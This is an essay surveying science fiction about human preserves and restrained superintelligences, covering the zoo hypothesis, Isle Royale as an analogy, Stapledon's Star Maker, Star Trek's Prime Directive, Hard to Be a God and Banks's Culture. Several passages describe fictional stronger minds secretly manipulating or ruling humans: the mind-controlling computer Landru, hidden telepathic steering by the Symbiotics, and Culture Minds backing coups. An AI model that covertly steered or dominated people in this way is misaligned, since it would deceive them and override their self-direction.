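# Human preserves and non-interfering superintelligences in science fiction

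## What a human preserve is, and what it means for a stronger mind to hold back

Science fiction has often placed humans near minds far stronger than their own, whether computers, alien species or the machine descendants of people. Many of these stories are about conquest or extinction, but in many others the stronger minds could take everything and mostly leave humans alone. People keep a planet, a region or a way of life, and the plot depends on why they keep it, how long they are likely to keep it, and whether it is really theirs. Such stories have appeared in novels, films and television series from the 1930s to the present.

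### Terms

A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that outdid people at all such tasks could design machines better than itself (quoted in Vinge, 1993). A standard example in fiction is the Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which run starships and artificial worlds. A superintelligence need not be a machine, and in 1937 Olaf Stapledon imagined one made up of fish and spiders.

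A *human preserve* is a place or sphere of life that stronger minds leave to humans, whether by choice, by rule or because they have no alternative. Examples are a planet where the machines in orbit never land and a court where only humans may be judges, even though machines would judge better. *Non-interference* means not using force, gifts or hidden influence to steer what happens there. This standard is demanding, since it rules out even sending grain or advice to a less developed world during a famine.

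A *guardian* is a stronger mind or machine that protects a human domain or enforces its limits. A single satellite could do both by destroying incoming asteroids and any rockets launched from below. The people beneath it would live under a *technology ceiling*, a level of technology they are prevented from passing. They could have steamships and hospitals but never a space programme.

*Exit* is a real ability to leave an arrangement and live elsewhere on acceptable terms. A colonist who can board a ship and expect a home at the other end has exit, but an unlocked airlock is not enough for a colonist without a spacesuit. A *stable arrangement* is one that no party has both the ability and a reason to break, even as circumstances change. If machines spare the Earth only because asteroids are easier to mine, the arrangement is not stable, because the Earth could become the easier source.

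### Zoos and preserves

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Zoo* defines a zoo as an enclosure that its inmates may not leave and in which others may observe them at will. It distinguishes the zoo from the wildlife preserve, the reservation and the utopia, among other enclosed places. It does not explain each contrast, but the two conditions in its definition account for most of them.

People watch the animals in a wildlife preserve, sometimes very closely, but as a rule nobody stops one that walks out. A reservation is land that a stronger power has assigned to a people. Its residents can in principle come and go and have privacy, but if an overseer can refuse them permission to travel, the reservation is close to being a zoo. No keeper watches the citizens of a utopia, who stay because they like it there. A sealed place that nobody watches is more like a quarantine.

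The other features people associate with zoos are optional under this definition. Keepers may experiment on the inmates, breed them or put them on show, but a pleasant suburb where none of this happens can still be a zoo.

According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, zoo stories outside the genre tend to begin in a literal zoo and widen into metaphor, while characters in science fiction more often begin somewhere that merely resembles a zoo and discover that it is one. The film *The Truman Show* (1998), whose hero learns that his home town is a television set, follows this pattern. In two Isaac Asimov stories of the 1950s, "Breeds There a Man...?" and "Jokester", the Earth turns out to be more like a Petri dish. In A. Bertram Chandler's "The Cage" (1957), aliens cage a group of humans who have lost their technology, and take them for animals until the humans catch and cage the local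 equivalent of a mouse.

Characters in these stories discover what kind of place they live in by trying to leave or by coming across the observer, because they cannot tell from their surroundings. Any account of a preserve therefore has to cover what its inhabitants know as well as how its keepers act.

### Five questions and an island

Five questions bring out how any such arrangement works:

1. Who drew the boundary?
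2. Who can cross it?
3. Who enforces it, and against whom?
4. What do the humans know?
5. What do the stronger minds gain?

They apply just as well to a real nature reserve, where people are the stronger minds. Isle Royale, a remote island in Lake Superior, is a United States national park where researchers have studied wolves and moose since 1958.

People drew the park's boundary before there were any wolves there. The National Park Service's *Foundation Document Overview* (2016) dates the park's authorisation to 1931 and its establishment to 1940. The wolves walked over the frozen lake in the late 1940s.

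No rule stops a wolf from leaving Isle Royale, but in practice it needs an ice bridge to the mainland. Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026) reports that the bridge lasted only two weeks in the bitterly cold winter of 2026. Human visitors face tighter rules. The National Park Service's *Superintendent's Compendium* (2026) bars the public from 1 November to 15 April but exempts officials, and researchers make their winter count from a ski plane during the closure. Pets may not cross at all, even aboard a boat, because an imported disease could devastate an isolated population, according to the National Park Service's *Pets*.

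The Park Service enforces the limits mostly against people, who risk a fine of up to $5,000 or six months in prison, but also against wolves, which cannot know that the limits exist. The National Park Service's *Lethal Removal of Food-Conditioned Wolf at Isle Royale National Park* (2025) records that staff killed a wolf in August 2025, after visitors had reported a growing number of incidents and attempts at deterrence had failed.

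As far as anyone can tell, the wolves don't know about the park, even those that have worn its radio collars. People get recreation, knowledge and a good deal of pleasure from it. The park's founding purposes include public enjoyment and scientific study, and Sarah Hoy, who co-leads the count, told Michigan Tech that watching wolves court and play was a privilege. The wolves' security depends on people continuing to want these benefits.

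It is harder to say whether the Park Service holds back. In the National Park Service's *Making Management Decisions*, a former superintendent quotes its policy, which is to avoid or minimise intervention except where "natural" conditions need restoring. That exception mattered when the wolves began to die out. The National Park Service's *Why Relocate Wolves to Isle Royale?* reports that their number fell from 50 in 1980 to two in 2018, a father and daughter who were also half-siblings. Doing nothing had one listed advantage, the least impact on wilderness. Its listed disadvantages were the probable loss of the wolves and a surge in moose numbers that could end in mass starvation. The agency brought 19 wolves to the island in 2018 and 2019.

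By early 2026 there were 37 wolves. The moose had fallen from 2,000 in 2019 to 524, and wolves had killed about 24 per cent of them within a year. For the first time in 68 years, the winter survey team saw no calves. Rescuing the wolves had led to the deaths of many moose, but leaving the moose alone had meant heavy damage to the island's fir trees, which was a major reason for bringing in wolves.

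There may have been no neutral option. Ice bridges had become rarer as the climate warmed, so human activity had already helped isolate the island before anyone asked whether humans should intervene. Stronger minds in a story face the same problem whenever their ordinary activities, such as mining or traffic, change conditions inside a preserve, because they may have interfered by accident before they decide not to intervene.

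### Holding back and staying out of sight

Unlike the rangers of Isle Royale, who work openly, stronger minds in fiction often hide, and their hiding is easy to mistake for restraint.

The distinction matters in astronomy too. John A. Ball proposed in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that extraterrestrial intelligence might be common, and that we hear nothing from it because it has set us aside as part of "a wilderness area or zoo". (The proposal includes no ban on humans leaving, so on the stricter definition it describes a preserve.) Ball's *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1985) arranges the possibilities on a scale. Other civilisations might know about us and not care, study us discreetly without "dabbling" (the zoo hypothesis proper), study us and dabble now and then, or run the Earth as a laboratory. All of these could look much the same from Earth.

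Ball cared about where dabbling starts because it would undermine human knowledge. If someone is secretly adjusting our affairs, we can't trust the results of our experiments or any conclusion that rests on them. This objection holds even if the meddlers are kind, because people can't learn from what happens to them if they don't know which events they caused themselves.

Hiding can still be part of holding back. Ball cites an argument by two other scientists, Kuiper and Morris, that full access to a superior civilisation's knowledge would abort our own development, and he adds that he would not care to be a perpetual pupil. If sharing knowledge changes how a people develops, a stronger mind that wants to leave them alone may have to stay out of sight. But the same reasoning can excuse secret rule. The Arisians of E. E. Smith's Lensman novels direct the development of younger species over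 immense stretches of time and, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prime Directive*, hide this to avoid making them feel inferior. Benevolent hidden rulers are common enough in the genre that the encyclopedia's *Secret Masters* has a name for them, "Secret Guardians". They differ from Ball's watchers in their conduct, which the people they watch over cannot see.

Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937) contains both kinds of hiding. Its narrator, an Englishman whose mind has left his body, travels the cosmos with other disembodied explorers. In a small cluster of stars outside the main galaxy they find the Symbiotics, a partnership of fish-like and spider-like beings who have merged by telepathy into a single communal mind. Several planets in the cluster have native peoples at what Stapledon calls a "pre-utopian" stage, roughly that of twentieth-century humanity. The Symbiotics never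 visit these worlds, but they mine uninhabited planets nearby. They carefully stay hidden because they fear the natives would lose their independence of mind. Once a native people has built its own utopia and begun to explore space, the Symbiotics let themselves be discovered, and in time the natives join them as equals.

Readers often take this as an early statement of non-interference, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction quotes it as one, but the quotation leaves out an exception in the middle of the sentence. In certain crises, the Symbiotics secretly send a telepathic influence that helps the natives face their difficulties more vigorously. A world that reaches the crisis of modern Europe then passes straight on to world unity with what looks like natural ease, and its people presumably believe they did it themselves. This is interference by the definition above, and it happens at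 the most important moment in their history.

The Symbiotics do leave some other native worlds alone, because these prove incapable of progress. They keep them for scientific interest, and Stapledon himself compares the inhabitants to wild animals in national parks. Civilisation on these planets rises, mechanises, destroys itself in war and sinks back to barbarism, over and over for aeons, while unsuspected observers watch. This is the purest non-interference in the book and also the most chilling, but it requires little sacrifice. The Symbiotics own scores of planetary systems and can build artificial planets, so their patience with these "museum pieces" is poor evidence of what they would do if they were short of room.

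Stapledon also shows restraint openly. When empires of fanatical worlds overrun the galaxy, a few highly developed worlds could defeat them. Despite desperate appeals, they refuse, because remaking themselves for war would destroy what is best in them, and three of them let the empires annihilate them without a fight. The Symbiotics had long since turned their attention away from the main galaxy, and did not look back until the first of these worlds was destroyed. The second is destroyed while they are still studying the situation. By then they know they could prevent another such loss, yet they calmly wait for the third before they step in, using a telepathic influence that wakes individual consciences inside the empires. The empires collapse, but their people, bred for conquest, cannot learn to live any other way, and they sink into apathy or turn on one another. Near the end of the novel,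 the narrator glimpses the Star Maker, who creates universe after universe and contemplates them more as an artist than as a parent.

### From Stapledon to the singularity

In the 1960s *Star Trek* made non-interference a named regulation, the Prime Directive, and from 1987 Banks's Culture novels showed humans living openly among superintelligent machines. Vinge, meanwhile, was arguing that such machines might be close. He used the word "singularity" for their arrival in a 1983 magazine piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, and set out the full case in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The singularity is the point at which minds greater than human ones begin to drive progress, so fast that older ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought science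 fiction writers had felt it first, as "an opaque wall across the future", because even their most careful extrapolations now reached something unknowable in the near future. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* lists some of the ways writers have handled this problem. In Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) the characters lie in suspended time while the rest of humanity vanishes. Charles Stross set *Singularity Sky* (2003) long after the event, and in *Accelerando* (2005) he had recognisably human characters watch the remaking of the solar system from outside. A human preserve solves the same problem for a novelist, since readers can follow the people inside it while the mind beyond the boundary stays unexplained.

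## Non-interference as a fixed rule: Star Trek's Prime Directive

The heroes of *Star Trek* are people, most of them human, rather than superintelligences, but they have faster ships and better medicine than many of the peoples they meet. They serve in Starfleet, the exploration and defence service of the Federation, an alliance of planets. Starfleet's first general order, the Prime Directive, forbids them to interfere in less developed societies. Jack Williamson had used the same name in 1947 for an order to robots that had nearly the opposite effect, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes. Writers have kept returning to Starfleet's order since 1967, so there is plenty of material on what happens to restraint when the stronger party makes it law and applies that law itself.

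### What the order forbids, and to whom

The classic wording of the Prime Directive comes from "Bread and Circuses", which series creator Gene Roddenberry wrote with producer Gene L. Coon. TrekCore's *Bread and Circuses* dates the first broadcast to 15 March 1968. Captain Kirk of the starship Enterprise has found a planet that resembles ancient Rome, and his officers remind one another of the rules: "no identification of self or mission", no interference with "the social development of said planet", and no references to space, other worlds or more advanced civilisations.

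The philosopher Decker (2015) points out in *Going Where No One Has Gone Before, Gingerly?* that these are all negative duties. They forbid certain actions but require none, so a crew that watches a flood from orbit and does nothing has fully complied.

The episode takes the order seriously. Merik, a merchant captain whose ship was damaged there six years earlier, decided that the outside world must never learn of the planet, so he brought his crew down to live on it and became its First Citizen. Kirk regards this as a violation, but Merik dies before anyone can charge him. When the Romans capture Kirk's party, his engineer, Scott, limits himself to briefly blacking out the city, and Kirk commends him for it.

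The fan-written encyclopedia Memory Alpha has pieced together the Prime Directive's scope from several hundred hours of television. The order mainly protects peoples who don't know that other worlds exist, but it also covers the internal affairs of peoples who do, such as the Klingon Empire. It binds Starfleet and the merchant service but not private citizens, and by the 24th century Starfleet may not even forcibly remove a citizen who has upset a planet's culture. The order would be a weak boundary for a preserve because it restrains only the guardian's own staff.

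The written text of the Prime Directive first appeared on screen in 2021, in the animated series *Prodigy*. Its first section repeats the prohibitions of 1968, adds a ban on interfering with cultural and technological development, and applies to any civilisation without a "commensurate" level of technology or social development. The second section requires crews to study civilisations that have reached that level before engaging with them, to obey local restrictions, and still not to interfere with their social development.

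In practice the line is usually warp drive, which lets ships travel faster than light. Ethics Sage's *Utilitarian Reasoning and the Prime Directive* reports that the philosopher David K. Johnson defends this on the grounds that once a people has warp drive, outside influence is inevitable and they have arguably invited it. That is a sensible reason to lift the ban at that point, but warp drive is a poor measure of maturity. Tyktor, in *Interference by Default*, objects that a species might never build a starship because of where it lives or what it is made of, however advanced its science and politics. One of his readers adds that the Vulcans first contacted Earth just after the first human warp flight, so the Federation may have based its rule on an accident of human history.

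Later writers also gave some weight to what the other society wants. In "First Contact" (1991), an episode of *The Next Generation*, Captain Picard reveals himself to the leader of a planet that is about to develop warp drive. The leader concludes that his people are not ready, slows the warp programme and asks the visitors to leave, which they do. This is one of the few cases in which someone from the protected society makes the decision, although the planet's public never hears about it.

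### The case for allowing no exceptions

In "Symbiosis" (1988), Picard gives the official reasoning that whenever humans have interfered with a less developed civilisation, however good their intentions, the results have been "invariably disastrous". History lends this some support, since contact between very unequal societies has usually gone badly for the weaker one. A commenter on Tyktor's essay cites the native peoples of Australia and the Americas, and adds that newcomers can displace a people without meaning any harm, just by out-competing it.

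But that record is mostly about settlers, traders and armies who wanted something and stayed, so it is weak evidence about a crew that wants nothing and leaves. Another reader suggests that the Federation could simply ban enslavement, forced conversion and displacement, and let willing cultures mix. The first reader replies that a ban on contact is more practical than a set of laws against abuses. That seems right for a trading post, but not for a ship that nudges an asteroid aside without anyone noticing. Dvorsky (2007), in *Star Trek's 'Prime Directive' is stupid*, complains that the order rules out even well-meant help given in complete secrecy. The series is not consistent about this. In "The Paradise Syndrome" (1968), the Enterprise has come to stop an asteroid from hitting an inhabited planet, and nobody mentions the directive.

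Even visitors who want nothing from a planet can't foresee what their help will do. In "Whistlespeak" (2024), an episode of *Discovery*, another species has long ago secretly built five weather towers, disguised as mountains, to save a pre-industrial people from dust storms. The people conclude that gods rescued them. By the time a Starfleet crew arrives, four towers have failed, the last is failing, and the locals are sacrificing people to bring rain. Captain Burnham breaks the Prime Directive and tells one of them the truth, partly to save a friend from being sacrificed and partly because someone must learn to maintain the remaining tower.

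It's a horrible outcome, but without the towers nobody would have been left to build a religion. Inaction can also have effects that nobody foresees. In *Prodigy*, Starfleet's arrival at the planet Solum divides its people over whether to join the Federation. Starfleet declines to take sides in the civil war that follows, the war ruins the planet, and a survivor travels back in time to take revenge. Uncertainty about distant effects is a reason for care whether or not one intervenes, but it can't favour standing by when that would soon and certainly lead to extinction.

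The next claim is that good intentions don't reduce the harm. In "Patterns of Force" (1968) a Federation historian, John Gill, tries to give a chaotic planet the efficiency of Nazi Germany without the cruelty, and gets the cruelty too. The economist Varoufakis (2021) sets this beside a breach that works. In "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967) two planets fight their war by computer, and citizens whom the computer counts as casualties report to be killed. Kirk wrecks the machinery, which leaves both sides to choose between a real war and peace, and one of them starts looking for peace. The two episodes support only the modest claim that good intentions are not enough. Gill set up a government and put himself at the head of it, while Kirk took away one machine, and that difference in method mattered at least as much as either man's motives. (In both cases, of course, a scriptwriter chose how things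 turned out.)

The last step, from "usually harmful" to "never allowed", depends on the character of the people applying the rule. Picard makes the case best in "Pen Pals" (1989), when his officers want to save a planet from earthquakes. He asks whether they would also step in to stop an epidemic, a war or an oppressive government, and they grow less sure with each question. He tells them that the directive is there partly to protect the crew from their own emotions. A flat ban takes away the choice because officers who may make exceptions will make them where their sympathies or interests lie, and will afterwards believe that they were being reasonable.

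Decker recasts this as a dispute within utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. An act utilitarian judges each case separately, while a rule utilitarian follows rules that tend to produce good results. Decker suggests that Starfleet may want both: junior officers treat the directive as absolute, while experienced captains and admirals weigh each conflict on its merits. He admits that this is a double standard. It also leaves the exceptions unwritten, and he asks what criteria would govern them. An institution that openly relied on judgment would look more like Contact, the organisation that handles other civilisations in Banks's Culture novels.

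Starfleet has never really had a flat ban on interference. Janet Stemwedel, the ethics and science writer whose essay prompted Decker's, observed that anyone determined to avoid all influence on aliens should stay at home. Starfleet instead builds hidden observation posts, which an order that put the safety of the observed people above everything else would not allow. In "Who Watches the Watchers" (1989), one of these posts malfunctions and explodes in view of the locals, a people who had given up religion, and they begin to worship Picard. He has to bring one of them aboard his ship, and later take an arrow, to convince them that he is mortal.

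### Kirk and the computer

The directive first appeared in "The Return of the Archons", which aired on 9 February 1967. Varoufakis points out that this was a few hours after American aircraft had bombed the harbour at Haiphong. In the episode, the people of Beta III are placid and smiling, except during a scheduled night of riot. An unseen ruler called Landru controls their minds and absorbs anyone who resists. Landru is a computer that a wise man of the same name built thousands of years earlier to keep his people at peace. When Kirk decides to destroy it, his science officer, Spock, starts to remind him of the directive, but Kirk interrupts to say that it refers to "a living, growing culture". He persuades the computer that it is harming the society it exists to protect, and it destroys itself. A team of specialists stays behind to help the population get used to freedom.

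Eruditorum Press' *You Will Be Assimilated* calls "The Return of the Archons" both the first appearance of the Prime Directive and its first deconstruction, which is fair. Kirk's exception is still defensible, because if non-interference is meant to let a people direct its own life, a people under mind control has no self-direction to protect. But Kirk should not have been the one to decide this alone, since Landru was threatening to kill his crew and Kirk therefore had a strong interest in the answer.

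The exception is also easy to apply too broadly. In "The Apple" (1967), Kirk destroys another computer, Vaal, which looks after a small population and demands their service in return. This time the people seem happy, and Spock has serious misgivings. Here too, the machine is attacking the Enterprise.

The cartoon series *Lower Decks* returned to Beta III in a 2020 episode set more than a century after the original story, with Landru running again. A Starfleet captain complains that somebody should have been monitoring the planet, and her first officer answers that the Prime Directive forbids it unless Starfleet gives the order. The directive kept crews from checking on the results of overthrowing Beta III's government, even though it had not prevented the overthrow.

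### Three dying peoples

In "Pen Pals", a girl called Sarjenka on Drema IV sends out a radio message asking whether anybody is there. Data, the android officer of Picard's Enterprise, answers yes and talks to her for eight weeks, until he understands that her planet is breaking apart. Memory Alpha's *Pen Pals (episode)* describes the staff meeting that follows. Worf, the Klingon security officer, calls the Prime Directive "an absolute". The ship's doctor finds that rigidity callous and "even a little cowardly". Riker, the first officer, wonders whether the planet's end is part of a cosmic plan, which would make it hubris to interfere. Troi, the ship's counsellor, replies that the ship's presence could be part of the same plan. Her reply should defeat Riker's argument, since a plan that covers everything gives the crew no reason to choose one course over another.

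Picard decides that the Enterprise will leave and orders Data to cut the link. As he does, the officers hear Sarjenka begging for help. Picard changes his mind, reasoning that the directive no longer applies because a plea has now come from the planet. The crew steady the planet with modified probes. Data has meanwhile brought Sarjenka aboard to save her life, so Picard has the doctor erase her memory of the ship, and Data returns her to her bed with a singing stone in her hand.

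In "Homeward", the people in danger don't ask for help. Tor.com's *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch on Homeward* (2013) explains that Boraal II will lose its atmosphere within 38 hours and that Worf's foster brother, Nikolai Rozhenko, is there as a cultural observer. He wants to save the village he has been studying. Picard refuses, and the crew watch as the planet becomes uninhabitable. But Rozhenko has already beamed the villagers, without their knowledge, into the ship's holodeck, a room that can imitate any landscape. They believe they are walking to a new home while the Enterprise carries them to another planet. One man wanders out, learns what has happened, and kills himself. The others settle on the new world, and Rozhenko stays with them and the woman expecting his child.

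The same captain faced the same stakes twice and reached opposite decisions, and the only difference that mattered under the rule was Sarjenka's message. That is a strange basis for deciding whether to save a planet. She reached the Enterprise because she owned a transmitter and because Data broke the directive by answering. The people of Boraal II could not have asked for help because they didn't know there was anyone to ask, and the directive exists to keep people like them from finding out. An exception for those who ask therefore excludes the people the directive is supposed to protect.

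The suicide is the best evidence in "Homeward" for Picard's side, because contact led a man to kill himself. But without contact, he would have died that same week along with everyone he knew.

In "Dear Doctor" (2002), an episode of the prequel series *Enterprise* set before the directive exists, the crew withholds a cure from a dying people even though they ask for help. The Valakians have a fatal genetic disease and have sent people into space to look for help. They share their planet with the Menk, a less advanced people whom they treat kindly but keep in a subordinate place. Dr Phlox, the ship's physician, finds a cure. He also finds signs that the Menk are growing more intelligent, and believes they will never flourish while the Valakians dominate the planet. He advises Captain Archer to withhold the cure. Archer is appalled at first, then agrees. He leaves medicine to ease the symptoms,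 and reflects that some day his people will need a "doctrine" about such things, because they did not come into space "to play God".

Theme Ontology's *the ethics of interfering in less advanced societies* describes the dilemma as saving one intelligent species at the possible future expense of another. This is a serious concern, because the Menk have interests and nobody has consulted them. Phlox, however, mostly makes the much weaker argument that evolution should take its course. CatholiCity's *The Stupid Prime Directive* finds it appalling that the script presents this as the tough but ethical choice. The critic is right about that much, because evolution has no goal that a cure could interfere with. Phlox also lets a people die based on a forecast of the Menk's bright future many generations ahead, even though the main argument for non-interference is that nobody can make such forecasts.

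### The Organians

Coon, usually credited with inventing the directive, also wrote the episode that reverses it. Memory Alpha's *Errand of Mercy (episode)* dates it to 23 March 1967, six weeks after "The Return of the Archons". With the Federation and the Klingons on the brink of war, Kirk and Spock go to the planet Organia to stop the Klingons from using it as a base. They find what looks like a medieval village, whose elders are polite but uninterested in protection. Spock's instruments show no progress as far back as they can measure, and he calls Organia "an arrested culture".

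The Klingons occupy the planet without resistance. Kirk urges the Organians to fight and blows up an ammunition dump to set an example, which horrifies them. An elder, Ayelborne, reveals Kirk's identity to the Klingon commander, Kor, then calmly frees Kirk and Spock from their cell. Kor appears to have two hundred villagers shot in reprisal. Kirk and Spock storm his headquarters. As more Klingons rush in, every weapon in the room becomes too hot to hold, and the same happens aboard both fleets.

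Ayelborne apologises for interfering. He explains that he is also standing on the home worlds of both powers, and that their forces will stay disabled until they stop fighting. The Organians are beings of pure energy who gave up bodies millions of years ago, so nobody has died on Organia, and the village was only scenery for visitors.

Mission Log's *Errand of Mercy* quotes an exchange in which Kirk angrily tells Ayelborne that the Organians have "no right to dictate" how the Federation handles its affairs. Kor objects on behalf of his own empire. When Kirk insists that both sides have the right, Ayelborne asks whether he means the right to wage war and kill millions of innocent people. Back on his ship, Kirk admits he is embarrassed that he was so angry with the Organians for preventing a war he didn't want.

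His complaint appeals to the principle of the Prime Directive, but from the position of the weaker party. Under that principle, a people has a right to run its own affairs, even badly, and a stronger power has no right to stop it. Ayelborne doesn't dispute that the Organians have interfered, but he thinks the number of lives at stake justifies it, as the doctor did in "Pen Pals" and Rozhenko did in "Homeward". He uses his power narrowly. He takes away the weapons but imposes no government and demands no tribute, and he asks both parties to leave because he and his colleagues find their emotions hard to bear.

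Restraint is also easy for the Organians, since nobody can hurt them. Their peace may have moved the conflict elsewhere instead of ending it. In "A Private Little War" (1968), the Klingons secretly arm one side on a primitive planet, and Kirk arms the other, citing the need for a balance of power.

A prequel episode, "Observer Effect" (2005), gives the Organians a non-interference rule of their own. Two of them watch how a human crew copes with a lethal virus, a test they have long used on passing species. One breaks the rule and saves the victims. The senior observer then expects preparations for contact with humanity to take about five thousand years, although "Errand of Mercy" takes place a little over a century later.

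### Whom the rule protects

Spock was careful and had good instruments, yet he classified the Organians as an "arrested culture." He later said they were as far above him as he was above the amoeba. The mistake matters more than the episode suggests, because Kirk had just overthrown the government of Beta III under what was in substance the same label. The legal scholar Matamoros Pineda (2026), in *To Boldly Imagine New Legal Worlds*, argues that this power to classify undermines the directive. In her account, Starfleet alone decides who counts as developed, mostly by looking at their technology, and so keeps the colonial hierarchy that the order was meant to reject. Her criticism holds even when the officer is honest, as Spock was, because the people he is classifying have no way to correct him.

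Most of the recognised exceptions to the Prime Directive are too easy to stretch, including the most principled one. In 1859 the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that outsiders should keep out of a purely domestic struggle but may step in when a foreign power is already supporting one side, because doing so only restores the balance. Imperial & Global Forum's *J. S. Mill, the Prime Directive, and the Theory of Moral Intervention* (2018) finds the same reasoning in "Redemption" (1991). Picard refuses to help the Klingon leader in a civil war until he suspects that a rival empire, the Romulans, is supplying the rebels. He then proposes a blockade that will expose the shipments without attacking anyone. Picard's plan is careful, but Starfleet officers can and do justify almost any intervention by claiming that they are only restoring what would have happened anyway.

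The lawyer Peltz (2003) concludes in *On a Wagon Train to Afghanistan* that the directive is an aspiration, not a rule of law, and that violation is part of its nature. The record mostly supports this. In "The Drumhead" (1991), an admiral counts nine violations by Picard in three and a half years. Picard replies that he reported his reasons each time, and he keeps his command. Another standing order, General Order 24, allows a captain in some circumstances to destroy the entire surface of an inhabited planet.

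Even as an aspiration, the Prime Directive can still do some good. Captains have to write down their reasons for interfering, and Starfleet has grounds to punish officers who meddle on their own account. In "The Omega Glory" (1968), Captain Tracey fights in a local war with his phaser because he thinks the planet holds the secret of long life. Kirk arrests him, which protects the people who live there.

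The Prime Directive fails when the Federation itself wants something. In the film *Star Trek: Insurrection* (1998), the Federation's council authorises the secret removal of about six hundred people, the Ba'ku, from a planet whose rings could double lifespans across the Federation. The admiral in charge argues that the directive doesn't apply because the Ba'ku are not native to the planet and were never meant to be immortal, and that moving them would only restore their natural evolution. The Ba'ku have no court in which to answer him. They keep their home because Picard disobeys a direct order and takes up arms against his own side.

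## Case-by-case intervention in weaker societies: the Strugatskys and the Culture's Contact section

Starfleet's captains exercise judgment while claiming to follow a rule. A more candid approach is to drop the rule, intervene when the likely good outweighs the likely harm, and otherwise watch. This requires forecasting how a society would develop with and without the intervention, then choosing between the two on behalf of people who usually don't know there is a choice. The Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky wrote about how this affects the observer, and Banks wrote about the Culture's Contact section, an institution that believes it has become good at the forecasts.

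### An observer in Arkanar

In the Strugatskys' *Hard to Be a God* (1964), agents from a peaceful future Earth live in disguise on a planet with a medieval human society. One of them, Anton, plays a nobleman called Don Rumata in the kingdom of Arkanar. His superiors believe that too much help would disturb the natural course of history, so his job is mostly to observe. He can outfight any swordsman in the country, but he has never killed anyone in a duel there.

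The first minister, Don Reba, is persecuting educated people, whom he blames for the kingdom's misfortunes. Rumata smuggles some of them abroad. He tells his colleagues that Arkanar is turning into a fascist police state, which medieval societies on Earth never did, and that they must do more. Don Kondor, an older and more experienced observer, thinks Rumata has become too involved to see the larger picture. Reba then arranges the deaths of the king and the young prince, lets criminals loot the city, and calls in the army of a religious order, which slaughters both criminals and guardsmen and makes Reba governor. Rumata frees a physician, Budach, from prison but leaves the new regime in place. When soldiers come to his house to seize Kira, the woman he loves, one of them shoots her through a window. Rumata draws his swords and fights his way to the palace, where he apparently kills Reba.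 The other Earthmen put the whole city to sleep with gas and take Rumata home. In the last scene, a childhood friend flinches at red stains on his hands, which turn out to be strawberry juice.

The policy of watching harms the people of Arkanar most, but it also harms the watcher, and the policy depends on him. A decent person made to watch torture for years will keep to it only as long as he can bear it. When Rumata finally acts, he does so in a rage and without a plan, and Arkanar is hardly better off. Removing Reba a year earlier might have saved thousands of people. His superiors could reply that somebody else would have called in the Order, and the novel doesn't settle who is right.

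By any strict standard, Rumata had been interfering all along by smuggling out poets and doctors. This may have deprived Arkanar of some of the people best able to oppose Reba, although Reba would probably have killed most of them.

The best argument for leaving Arkanar alone comes from Budach. Rumata asks him what he would request from an all-powerful god, and explains how each wish would go wrong. Budach finally says the only true gift would be to leave people to their own affairs. Rumata answers that he can't bear the sight of their suffering. Budach thinks they are discussing theology, but this is as close as anyone from Earth comes to asking a local what Earth should do.

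The brothers first planned a light adventure like *The Three Musketeers*. According to Boris Strugatsky, they made it a story about the fate of intellectuals after the Soviet authorities attacked abstract art in the winter of 1962–63. The minister was called Rebia in the manuscript until another writer warned that the anagram of Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, was too obvious. Soviet readers could therefore see themselves in the people of Arkanar as easily as in the visitors from Earth.

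In later novels the Strugatskys gave Earth a corps of "Progressors", secret agents who speed up the development of backward societies. Banks's Contact section does similar work on a much larger scale.

### Contact and its evidence

Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* describes Contact as the part of the Culture that discovers and studies other civilisations and, "if thought prudent", interacts with them. The Culture has about thirty trillion people, and Contact is a small part of it. Special Circumstances, a smaller part still, does the spying and the dirty work. *A Political History of the Future* (2018) describes its methods as ranging from nudges towards better government to coups and civil wars.

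Contact does have scruples. The Culture doesn't generally encourage immigration, which Banks says looks too much like "a disguised form of colonialism". Contact tries neither to drain a civilisation of its ablest people, as Rumata did, nor to turn it into a small copy of the Culture. It also polices its own side better than Starfleet does. If a Culture citizen takes a private ship to a backward planet hoping to become its god, Contact follows, ready to prevent any harm.

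Contact differs most from Rumata's employers in claiming to have evidence that its interference is right. In a 2010 interview Banks said that the Culture "can prove statistically" that interfering is morally right. His characters are less confident. In *Use of Weapons* (1990) the agent Diziet Sma tells a recruit, Zakalwe, that "we even think we can prove it, but we can never be sure". She compares the work of Special Circumstances to black holes, because the normal laws of right and wrong break down in it. Zakalwe remarks that some people might think this a good excuse for bad behaviour, and she concedes that they might be right.

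Contact has at least one clear success. In *The Player of Games* (1988), it sends a champion player to Azad, a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a complicated game. He beats the emperor, and the empire collapses. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cultural Engineering* lists this and the disaster in *Look to Windward* as the two ends of the Culture's "persistent tampering" with other societies. But a list of successes and failures can't show that intervention works unless Contact also knows what happens to similar societies that it leaves alone.

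### Earth as a control group

In "The State of the Art" (1989), a Contact ship called the *Arbitrary* visits Earth in 1977. Sma, the narrator, spends months among Earth's people and argues that the Culture should intervene to fix the planet's problems. Her colleague Li, a *Star Trek* fan, recommends destroying the planet. Another colleague, Linter, likes Earth so much that he decides to stay. He has the ship remove the alterations that make Culture bodies durable, and he dies in a mugging in New York.

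The Minds reject both proposals and decide to leave Earth alone as a control group, with which Contact can compare the societies it has changed. The *Arbitrary* makes a joke of its own restraint. Although it could drown out every broadcast on the planet, it sends the BBC World Service a postcard requesting David Bowie's "Space Oddity", and finds it hilarious when the BBC doesn't play the song.

Medical researchers also use control groups, but their ethics would make Contact's hard to justify. As a rule, they may withhold a treatment from some patients only while they don't know whether it works better than the alternative. If Contact has proved that intervention does good, it has little excuse for leaving Earth to famine and the threat of nuclear war. If it hasn't, its coups elsewhere are much harder to defend. Contact could answer that it knows intervention helps on average but not whether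 it would help a planet like Earth, and that old comparisons become less useful as methods improve. That answer is reasonable up to a point, but patients in a trial have agreed to take part and can drop out, whereas nobody on Earth knows there is a trial.

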